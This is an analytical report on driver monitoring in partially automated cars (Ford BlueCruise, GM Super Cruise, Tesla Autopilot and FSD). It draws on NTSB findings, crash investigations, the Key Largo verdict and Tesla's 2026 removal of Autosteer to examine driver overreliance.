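### From the first warning to the lockout

BlueCruise has an infrared camera on top of the steering column. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how this monitoring works in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Software uses the driver's head position and gaze to estimate which zone they are looking at, such as the center screen, the instrument panel or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when that zone is the front windshield.

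A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the visual warning comes first and the chime three seconds later. A continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel come next. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count.

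Ford restricts hands-free driving with BlueCruise to the system's operational design domain, which consists of highways that Ford has approved and has detailed maps of, at up to 80 mph. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and checks both gaze and steering torque. This mode combines steering and speed control on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, describes how Super Cruise signals to the driver through a bar of lights on the steering wheel. The bar flashes green when the driver should look at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, it flashes red, which means they must take over the steering. If they don't take over promptly, they can't use Super Cruise again until the next time they start the car. If they still do nothing, the car eventually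 stops in its lane.

GM first limited Super Cruise to about 130,000 miles of freeway. It later added other divided highways, some with junctions and driveways, the type of road where the Williston and Delray Beach drivers died. GM's maps therefore now allow the system on some roads with crossing traffic, which the driver has to watch for.

When the driver steers, BlueCruise keeps lane centering on, a design called cooperative steering, whereas Super Cruise pauses lane centering until the driver stops. In LeBlanc and colleagues' data, drivers steered at least once in 57% of the periods when Super Cruise was on, often to change lanes.

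### Two organizations rate the safeguards

Consumer Reports' *Ford's BlueCruise Remains CR's Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System* reports tests of 17 combined systems in 2022 and 2023. For keeping the driver engaged, BlueCruise scored 9 out of 10 and Super Cruise scored 8. No other system scored above 6, and Autopilot scored 3. But Autopilot scored 9 for steering and speed control, the same as BlueCruise and one point more than Super Cruise. These scores fit NHTSA's later criticism of Autopilot.

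Having a camera was not enough for a high score. Lucid and Nissan let drivers switch the camera off and keep using the combined system. Some Mercedes models kept steering even when the camera detected that the driver was inattentive.

Kelly Funkhouser, who managed vehicle technology at Consumer Reports, said that carmakers should build in proper safeguards "or not include both" functions. This is close to the critics' argument. Only the Ford and GM systems met the magazine's standard for driver monitoring. Taken literally, Funkhouser's rule meant that the makers of the other 15 systems should have improved their monitoring or stopped offering the two functions together.

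IIHS was harsher when it rated 14 systems in 2024. Cars.com's *Study: Most Automaker Partial Automation Driving Systems Need Improvements* reports that none was good. One, Lexus Teammate, was acceptable. Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal, and the other 11 were poor, including BlueCruise and Autopilot. IIHS judged them on these requirements:

- **Monitoring:** The car should respond if the driver looks away, hides their face or covers the camera. It should also respond if their hands leave the wheel or, in a hands-free system, if they hold a phone-sized object.
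- **Reminders:** An inattentive driver should get two kinds of warning within 10 seconds and a third within 20.
- **Emergency response:** If the driver ignores the warnings, the car should begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the trip.
- **Other safety features:** The system should not run if the driver is unbelted or has switched off emergency braking or lane-departure prevention.
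- **Driver involvement:** The driver should start or confirm every lane change and be able to steer without switching lane centering off. After a stop, cruise control should resume only if the driver is watching the road and the stop was short.

No system met the monitoring requirements. Super Cruise was the only one to take all three emergency steps, but it scored lower for changing lanes without the driver's input and for how it responded to steering. BlueCruise did well on reminders but took only one of the emergency steps. That step was presumably slowing the car, so the tested version apparently had no lockout.

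| | Consumer Reports: steering and speed control | Consumer Reports: keeping the driver engaged | IIHS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise | 9 | 9 | Poor |
| Super Cruise | 8 | 8 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 8 | 5 | Poor |
| Autopilot | 9 | 3 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 7 | 4 | Poor |

Consumer Reports ranked BlueCruise first overall, partly because it drove well, whereas IIHS rated only the safeguards. The NTSB later wrote that both organizations had rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its rivals. That seems inconsistent with the poor rating from IIHS, unless the NTSB meant individual scores, such as the one for reminders.

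Both sets of ratings show that Ford and GM had installed better equipment than Tesla. Neither measures how drivers behave, so they don't show whether Ford and GM customers spent more time watching the road.

### What owners thought was safe

IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, about 200 for each system. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise users were also the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe when driving unassisted became safe with the system on.

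The owners whose cars had the strongest monitoring also showed some of the clearest signs of overreliance, which complicates the case for cameras. The camera itself might contribute, because drivers who expect a warning whenever they look away for too long may feel safer looking away.

Other explanations are plausible. GM's commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Being able to let go of the wheel for long periods could itself suggest that the car needs little help. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about evenly split between men and women. People who already wanted a self-driving car may also have been more likely to buy a hands-free system.

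Few users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which had cooperative steering and required hands on the wheel, thought of the car as self-driving. That is encouraging for cooperative steering, but the system's name and advertising were also more modest, so the survey can't show how much the steering design mattered.

A Super Cruise owner who thinks texting is safe may still get a warning for looking down at a phone. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had switched off and would not restart, though some were confusing a temporary pause with a lockout. Most drivers who had received attention reminders said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer.

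### General Motors' field data

With funding from NHTSA, LeBlanc and colleagues at the University of Michigan and GM gathered more direct evidence of how drivers respond to a camera, using data that customers' cars sent to GM. Their first study covered 2,642 Cadillac sedans from early 2020 to early 2021. The second, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues' *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, covered 5,829 newer cars.

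| | 2018–2019 models | 2021 models |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with Super Cruise on | 1.7 million | 2.8 million |
| Times drivers used it | 304,376 | 422,459 |
| Uses with at least one attention reminder | 47% | 49% |
| Reminders that drivers resolved before a takeover request | 91% | 90% |
| Times the car stopped in its lane | 6 | 19 |

Drivers usually looked up when the car prompted them, as GM intended. But the car prompted them in about half of the periods of use, and half of those periods in the first study lasted less than 2.6 minutes. Some prompts came because the camera had lost track of the driver's eyes or head, so the figures overstate inattention by an unknown amount.

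The first study also found that 32% of the cars whose drivers used Super Cruise had at least one lockout, which happens when the driver doesn't take the wheel promptly when asked. These drivers weren't necessarily looking away, since only 24% of takeover requests followed an attention reminder, and more than half came because the system had reached a limit, such as missing lane markings. Critics fear that drivers won't be ready to take over, and a camera aimed at the eyes doesn't prevent this.

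The researchers found no automatic crash notifications from cars with Super Cruise on in either study. The first group of cars also had none in roughly 8 million miles on compatible roads with Super Cruise off. Crashes severe enough to trigger a notification are too rare on freeways for a sample of this size to show whether the system helps or harms.

Hard braking is much more common than crashes. In the first study, the odds of hard braking were 42% lower with Super Cruise than in a mixture of manual driving and driving with cruise control alone. But cruise control alone reduced the odds by 40% compared with manual driving in similar Cadillacs. The two comparisons have different baselines, so lane centering may have helped, but much of the benefit probably came from cruise control.

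Less hard braking can mean that the car keeps a sensible distance, or that the driver has failed to respond to a hazard. LeBlanc and colleagues had no video, so they could not tell what drivers had been doing, and their data did not distinguish the driver's braking from the car's.

### San Antonio, February 2024

In two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB had a record of where the driver was looking, which it had lacked at Williston. On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mach-E hands-free on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. Neither he nor the car braked before it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane. The Mach-E was traveling at about 75 mph, and the crash killed the CR-V's driver.

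The Ford driver later told the company that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The camera data show that he spent four of the last five seconds looking at the center screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each followed by a look at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The system still classified him as attentive because each look at the road restarted its count.

Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. That driver would be watching the road about 4% of the time.

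The San Antonio driver got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The warnings seem to have worked as Ford designed them, but they brought his eyes back to the road only briefly. Super Cruise's lockout might not have stopped him either, since it applies to drivers who don't respond to warnings.

The driver's earlier looks of five seconds or more are the better evidence that automation caused his distraction, because looks that long would be hard to manage at that speed while steering. His glances in the final five seconds aren't enough on their own. People driving by hand also glance at navigation screens, and none of his glances in those seconds lasted longer than two seconds, the limit that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens.

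An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a Chevrolet ahead had changed lanes in time. The Ford's cruise control was unlikely to help. To avoid false alarms, Ford had designed it so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

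Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E hands-free through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked before hitting a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died.

The camera system classified the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its one saved photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open. It also shows the edge of a dark object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel.

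NTSB investigators then had a driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held above the wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera faced the driver from below, so it could measure the direction of his gaze but not detect a phone between his face and the road.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably been using her phone, although investigators never obtained the phone and her records show no call or text at that moment. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. That much alcohol could explain why she didn't react even if she was looking at the road. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

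This crash is therefore weaker evidence of overreliance than the one in San Antonio. The driver had switched to hands-free driving less than 90 seconds before it, too recently for long, dull supervision to have worn down her attention. But whatever caused the crash, the investigators' test shows that a sober driver could also read a phone in that position without getting a warning.

### What the two agencies concluded

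The NTSB attributed both crashes to distraction caused by overreliance on automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to impairment. It found that Ford's monitoring "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". Yet it didn't list the monitoring among the causes or contributing factors of either crash, although it had listed Tesla's in the Mountain View crash. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda in the San Antonio crash, and in the Philadelphia crash it cited Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds.

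The agency considered Ford's design better than torque sensing alone, but asked Ford to fix both flaws in its monitoring and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports the NTSB's finding that even the newest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

The NTSB no longer treated better monitoring as sufficient, though it did not ask Ford to separate steering from speed control. It called designs that keep drivers engaged "a stronger approach" than instructions and warnings, and gave cooperative steering as an example. The Mach-E already had cooperative steering, but this does little to engage a driver who is allowed to let go of the wheel. The San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

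NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes* puts the number of cars under investigation at 129,222. According to EVMagz, the agency was examining whether BlueCruise has trouble detecting stationary vehicles at high speed and in poor visibility. In its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford that June, NHTSA said it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones.

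Comparing that number with the hundreds of crashes in the Autopilot investigation would be misleading, because Ford did not always know when its cars had crashed. The data its cars sent to the company did not show whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its combined systems to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439, but nobody knows how many Ford missed.

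### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Better software could narrow both gaps these crashes exposed. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already gives credit to systems that warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and that restart the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. It also tests whether a car can detect a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Such a system might have warned the San Antonio driver again, though two warnings in half a minute had not kept his eyes on the road.

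A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else is harder to detect. The NTSB distinguishes this mind-wandering, which people don't choose, from deliberate misuse such as texting. It also cites research in which drivers noticed a hazard but expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera wouldn't trigger a warning for these drivers or for those whose minds wander, because both are looking at the road.

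Brief looks at the road are also less useful when danger is rare. The NTSB describes a laboratory experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people missed obvious hazards 57% of the time after a short look. Highway drivers encounter stopped cars much less often than the participants encountered hazards, so a driver can look at the road enough to avoid a warning and still fail to notice a stopped car.

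People also daydream while steering by hand, so the cameras' limited ability to detect daydreaming supports separating lane centering from cruise control only if lane centering makes daydreaming worse. Ford could at least partly test this, because BlueCruise uses the same camera in its hands-free and hands-on modes. Ford could compare where the same drivers look on the same highways in each mode. If Ford also left the camera on while drivers used cruise control alone, it could measure how much more they look away when the car steers too.

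## Key Largo and Katy, crashes with the driver's foot on the accelerator

Turning a Tesla's steering wheel could switch off Autosteer but leave cruise control on, and NHTSA's Autopilot investigation linked this to 111 crashes. Pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed and stops cruise control from braking, but the car can keep steering itself. The 2023 recall dealt only with the first problem.

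### What the accelerator overrides

In a car with ordinary cruise control, a driver can press the accelerator to go faster, and the car returns to its set speed when they let go. The driver is also steering, so they are driving manually while they press the pedal. With Autopilot on, a driver who presses the accelerator may not be fully controlling either the steering or the speed.

The best account of how Autopilot responds when the driver presses the accelerator comes from a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Both sides agreed that Autopilot in a 2019 Model S stayed engaged when the driver pressed the accelerator a fifth of the way down. After six seconds, the instrument panel displayed a message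 that cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal also disabled automatic emergency braking.

A driver who misses that message has few other signs that the car will no longer slow for traffic. The car still follows the lane, so Autopilot seems to be working.

### Key Largo, April 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away, in a Model S he had owned for three months. Near the end of the trip he was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no central divider and almost no lighting. Tesla's manual advised against using Autosteer on such roads, but the car allowed it. The car limited cruise control to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph.

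The message about braking appeared about 66 seconds before the crash. McGee was trying to book a flight with American Airlines by phone when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The Tahoe struck two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

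McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or warn him about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert but no explanation.

### What the driver expected

"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He told police at the scene that he had been using cruise control and had looked down for his phone.

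McGee later testified that he had known Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he said he had thought of it as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes, and had expected it to stop for a parked car. His account clearly describes overreliance, because he accepted that he was responsible for driving and still trusted the car to compensate for a lapse. By then he had a reason to share the blame with Tesla, so his account deserves some caution.

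According to the car's records, McGee used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time, and in three months it locked him out 23 times for ignoring warnings. He often cleared a lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, Autopilot had already locked him out once, and he was one chime away from a second lockout.

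### What the two sides argued

Benavides' family and Angulo argued that Tesla's design had encouraged McGee's inattention. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, they said the car lacked a restriction on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

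Like the NTSB, they argued that the car could detect that it was on an unsuitable road and should have made Autosteer unavailable there. Tesla replied that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use the system. General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to mapped roads, but Tesla said that Super Cruise needs stricter safeguards because it is hands-free.

On monitoring, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla should have suspended drivers like McGee from Autopilot for a week. Moore reasoned that McGee would then either have been without Autopilot on the day of the crash or have paid more attention to avoid losing it. Tesla objected that a different penalty would have changed when the lockouts happened, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended that day. Bloom called this objection persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also noted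 that Tesla had since adopted week-long suspensions.

Tesla's main defense was that McGee was in control of the car. In a statement to NPR, published by WYSU (2025), the company denied that Autopilot had contributed to the crash and blamed McGee, who was searching for his phone while speeding and overriding the system with the accelerator. Tesla also argued that it had designed emergency braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked car.

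The Chamber of Commerce goes further, writing that McGee "overrode every safety feature" and was steering with one hand as he searched. That is hard to reconcile with Bloom's order, in which the car "continued to steer" while McGee pressed the pedal. He was controlling the speed, but Autosteer stayed on until the last two seconds.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had settled with Benavides' family separately. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

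In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

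The punitive damages may be the easiest part of the award for Tesla to reduce. Florida law generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters say it should apply to Tesla's share alone, which would allow about $128 million and cut the total to about $170 million.

They also argue that Tesla should pay no punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, points out that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It cites a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court that rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, Tesla will save a lot of money, but the court will not have decided whether Autopilot made McGee inattentive.

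### Two trials that Tesla won

Juries had sided with Tesla in two earlier Autopilot trials, both in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected the claims of a driver whose Model S had hit a curb on a city street with Autopilot on. Tesla argued that it had told drivers in the manual not to use the system on city streets.

The second trial, in Riverside County that October, was the first over a death. In 2019, a Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla said the driver had been drinking and it wasn't clear whether Autopilot was on. Marquette University Law School says the jury "had no trouble" clearing Tesla, though the vote was nine to three.

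The Riverside and Miami verdicts are compatible because the juries were answering different questions. The Riverside jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, meaning something was wrong with it when it left the factory. A car that worked exactly as Tesla intended would pass that test, even if its design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. The Miami plaintiffs complained about the design itself.

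The plaintiffs' roles in the crashes may also have affected the outcomes. Tesla could blame the Los Angeles plaintiff, who was driving, for ignoring its instructions, but Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot or seen its warnings.

### Legal fault and the cause of the crash

Under Florida law, the Miami plaintiffs could show that the design was defective in either of two ways. They could show that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way Tesla could reasonably foresee. Or they could show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They also had to show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injuries, though not necessarily the main cause. Because they sued under strict liability, they didn't have to prove that Tesla had been careless, except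 to win punitive damages.

This is a sensible way to decide who pays, but a researcher would need much stronger evidence to establish that Autopilot makes drivers inattentive. The 33% is a judgment about responsibility. It doesn't mean that Autopilot causes a third of such crashes, or that this one would have been a third less likely without it.

The plaintiffs' own experts admitted that the cause was uncertain. Moore agreed that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, the other expert, said it would be "speculative" to claim that McGee would not have reached for his phone without Autopilot. She also knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers do.

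The 23 lockouts show that McGee often ignored warnings to hold the wheel, but the car didn't issue those warnings when he steered by hand, so there is no comparable record of how he drove without Autopilot. Bloom thought it reasonable to infer that he was more distracted with it on, because without it he would have had to keep his hands on the wheel or risk leaving his lane.

That inference is plausible, and it points to automatic steering more than to the combination of features. When McGee bent down, he was controlling the speed and the car was steering, so few crashes on public roads come closer to testing lane centering alone. But he also believed the car would stop for obstacles, and that belief depended on more than steering. The combination may therefore have contributed by making him falsely confident in the braking.

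The three missing features would have differed in usefulness. A restriction by road type would have made McGee steer along all of Card Sound Road, though he could still have sped and reached for his phone. A camera might have warned him too late. Ford's BlueCruise warns drivers only after they have looked away for five seconds, and at 62 mph the car would have covered about 455 feet in that time. Automatic braking for the end of the road or a parked car would not have depended on his attention. But the Chamber of Commerce makes a fair point that more sensitive braking causes more false alarms, which can lead to rear-end crashes.

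### Katy, June 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight through a junction where it had to turn right, and crashed into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The 44-year-old driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using driver assistance, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). According to the police report, he was not drunk. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out while using Autopilot.

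The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, states that the car was using FSD (Supervised), not Autopilot, and that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, had said in June that the driver kept the pedal down even after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

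The Katy crash is weak evidence of overreliance. A driver who trusts a car too much typically fails to intervene when necessary, as McGee did when he didn't brake. Someone relying on FSD to handle a quiet street has no reason to floor the accelerator, and doing so would make a car without automation go just as fast. If the driver did pass out with his foot on the pedal, the same could have happened in an ordinary car. He might instead have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Automation could have contributed to that mistake, since a driver whose feet have been idle may be more likely to hit the wrong pedal, but the NTSB has reported no evidence that this happened.

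The Next Web also reports that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest he found the system too slow and might have regularly used the accelerator to speed it up, but they don't explain why he would press the pedal to the floor as he approached a house.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Katy crash, though some news coverage treated its finding as proof that the driver caused it. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge. It also says that flooring the accelerator disengaged FSD, but the NTSB says only that the driver overrode the system, and it hasn't said whether FSD was still steering afterward. In Key Largo the steering stayed on, but McGee had pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way down. At more than 70 mph, the car in Katy could hardly have made the right turn whether or not FSD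 was steering.

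## Tesla's removal of Autosteer from new cars in 2026

The car in the Katy crash was using FSD (Supervised), which by then was the only automatic steering available to buyers of most new Teslas in the US. On 22 January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the US and Canada. Reuters' *Tesla to charge subscription fee for some highway driver-assist features* (2026) reports that cruise control remained standard, but buyers who wanted the car to steer had to subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. Tesla also stopped selling Enhanced Autopilot, a middle tier that could change lanes.

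Tesla gave no reason for the change and did not immediately answer when Reuters asked for one. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Removes Autosteer From All Model 3 And Model Y Trims* that Musk replied to a post about the change on X, saying only that the price of FSD would rise as the software improved.

### Where Autosteer stayed

In October 2025, Tesla left Autosteer off the new, cheaper Standard versions of the Model 3 and Model Y. In January 2026, it removed it from the more expensive versions too. Buyers got a 30-day trial of FSD instead. The change mainly affected Model 3 and Model Y buyers, because the Model S and Model X already came with FSD in a mandatory package.

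Tesla Oracle's *Tesla replaces standard Autopilot with TACC, Musk explains why* (2026) reports that new cars kept emergency braking and Lane Departure Avoidance, Tesla's form of lane-keeping assistance. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) objected that lane keeping prevents crashes in which cars drift, but this confuses lane-keeping assistance with Autosteer, the continuous steering that Tesla removed. Electrek's stronger argument was that if Tesla says Autopilot makes its owners safer, it should want more of them to have it.

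Existing owners kept the features they had bought, according to Carscoops. Tesla also kept Autosteer in other countries. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January that new cars in China still came with basic Autopilot, and Tesla still lists it as standard in Ireland. If Tesla had decided that the combination was dangerous, it would have had little reason to leave it in all these cars. It could have switched Autosteer off remotely, since it had carried out the 2023 recall through a software update.

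### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, was the only outside body to put pressure on Tesla with a deadline. The DMV first accused Tesla of false advertising in 2022. It now dates its accusations to November 2023, probably because it amended them. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the case's title as a "First Amended Accusation".

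The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

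An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV that November. The judge wrote that the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, Electrek (2026) reports, and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

The California DMV announced a milder penalty on 16 December 2025 (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). It accepted the judge's findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

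On 17 February 2026, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licenses. But Tesla was also suing to overturn the decision and win back both names, according to *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026), which quotes a court filing dated 13 February. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

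The DMV argued that Tesla's marketing led to dangerous overreliance. The ruling gives that claim only limited support, because a name can mislead buyers without changing how they drive. Tesla says the DMV produced no evidence that California consumers were actually confused, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The company also says nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous.

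That may be a good defense against a charge of false advertising, but it doesn't address the concern about overreliance. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, testified that he knew his car did not drive itself, yet he expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla customers have also sued the company over its self-driving claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group.

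### Why Tesla made the change in January

Tesla dropped the word "Autopilot" when it did because the DMV's 60-day deadline was 14 February. More electric cars are sold in California than in any other state, so a month without sales there would have been expensive.

The deadline is a weaker explanation for dropping Autosteer itself. The DMV had objected to the name, so Tesla could have kept the function and renamed it. According to Carscoops, Tesla's listings had already replaced "Autopilot" with "Traffic-Aware Cruise Control with Autosteer". The order also applied only in California, but Tesla removed the function throughout the US and Canada. And the Standard models had lost Autosteer in October, before the judge proposed a decision, though Tesla might have been preparing to lose after the July hearing.

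Tesla's financial incentives explain more of the decision. Musk's pay package includes a goal of 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and Tesla had about 1.1 million at the end of 2025. Its finance chief had said in October that only 12% of customers had paid for FSD. A week before the January change, Musk announced that Tesla would stop selling FSD for a one-time payment of $8,000 and offer only subscriptions. Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) notes that he gave no rationale for that decision either.

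A buyer who had been content with Autosteer now had a reason to subscribe. Stumpf cites a YouTuber's secondhand account that a Tesla employee gave this as the reason for the October change. The subscription figures fit that explanation. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), active subscriptions, which include one-time purchases but not free trials, grew by 60,000 in the last quarter of 2025, 180,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and 200,000 in the second. Some of that growth has other causes, such as customers rushing to buy FSD outright before February and Tesla's first sales of FSD in several European countries.

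The DMV's order may have affected the timing, since Tesla had to rewrite its order pages anyway. But the company has never cited safety as a reason, and its actions in other markets suggest that safety was not the motive.

### Cruise control alone, or a larger combination

Whatever Tesla's motive for removing Autosteer, a new Model 3 without a subscription has roughly the features it would have if Tesla had met Consumer Reports' 2016 demand. But the magazine wanted automatic steering withheld only until Tesla improved its monitoring of drivers, whereas Tesla now offers it to drivers who pay.

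Tesla says that more than 55% of new cars delivered in North America in the second quarter of 2026 included an FSD subscription. As a rough calculation, suppose that if Tesla had kept Autosteer, 12 in every 100 buyers would have chosen FSD and the other 88 would have used basic Autopilot. With 55 now on FSD, about 43 have moved to a system that does more than Autopilot, and 45 have moved to cruise control alone. The 12% figure covers all of Tesla's customers rather than new buyers, so the number who moved up may be smaller, but Tesla has clearly pushed people in both directions.

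If the critics are right, drivers who now have only cruise control should pay more attention to the road, and the field trials give some support for this. Drivers who upgraded to FSD should pay less. Drivers using Autosteer had to handle turns, and those with the basic version also had to change lanes and take exits. Each of these tasks returned their attention to the road for a while. FSD does them all, so the driver may have nothing to do for the whole trip.

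A customer quoted by Reuters had used basic Autopilot for commuting and subscribed to FSD only for road trips. That driver must now either steer for the whole commute or supervise a car that does nearly all the driving.

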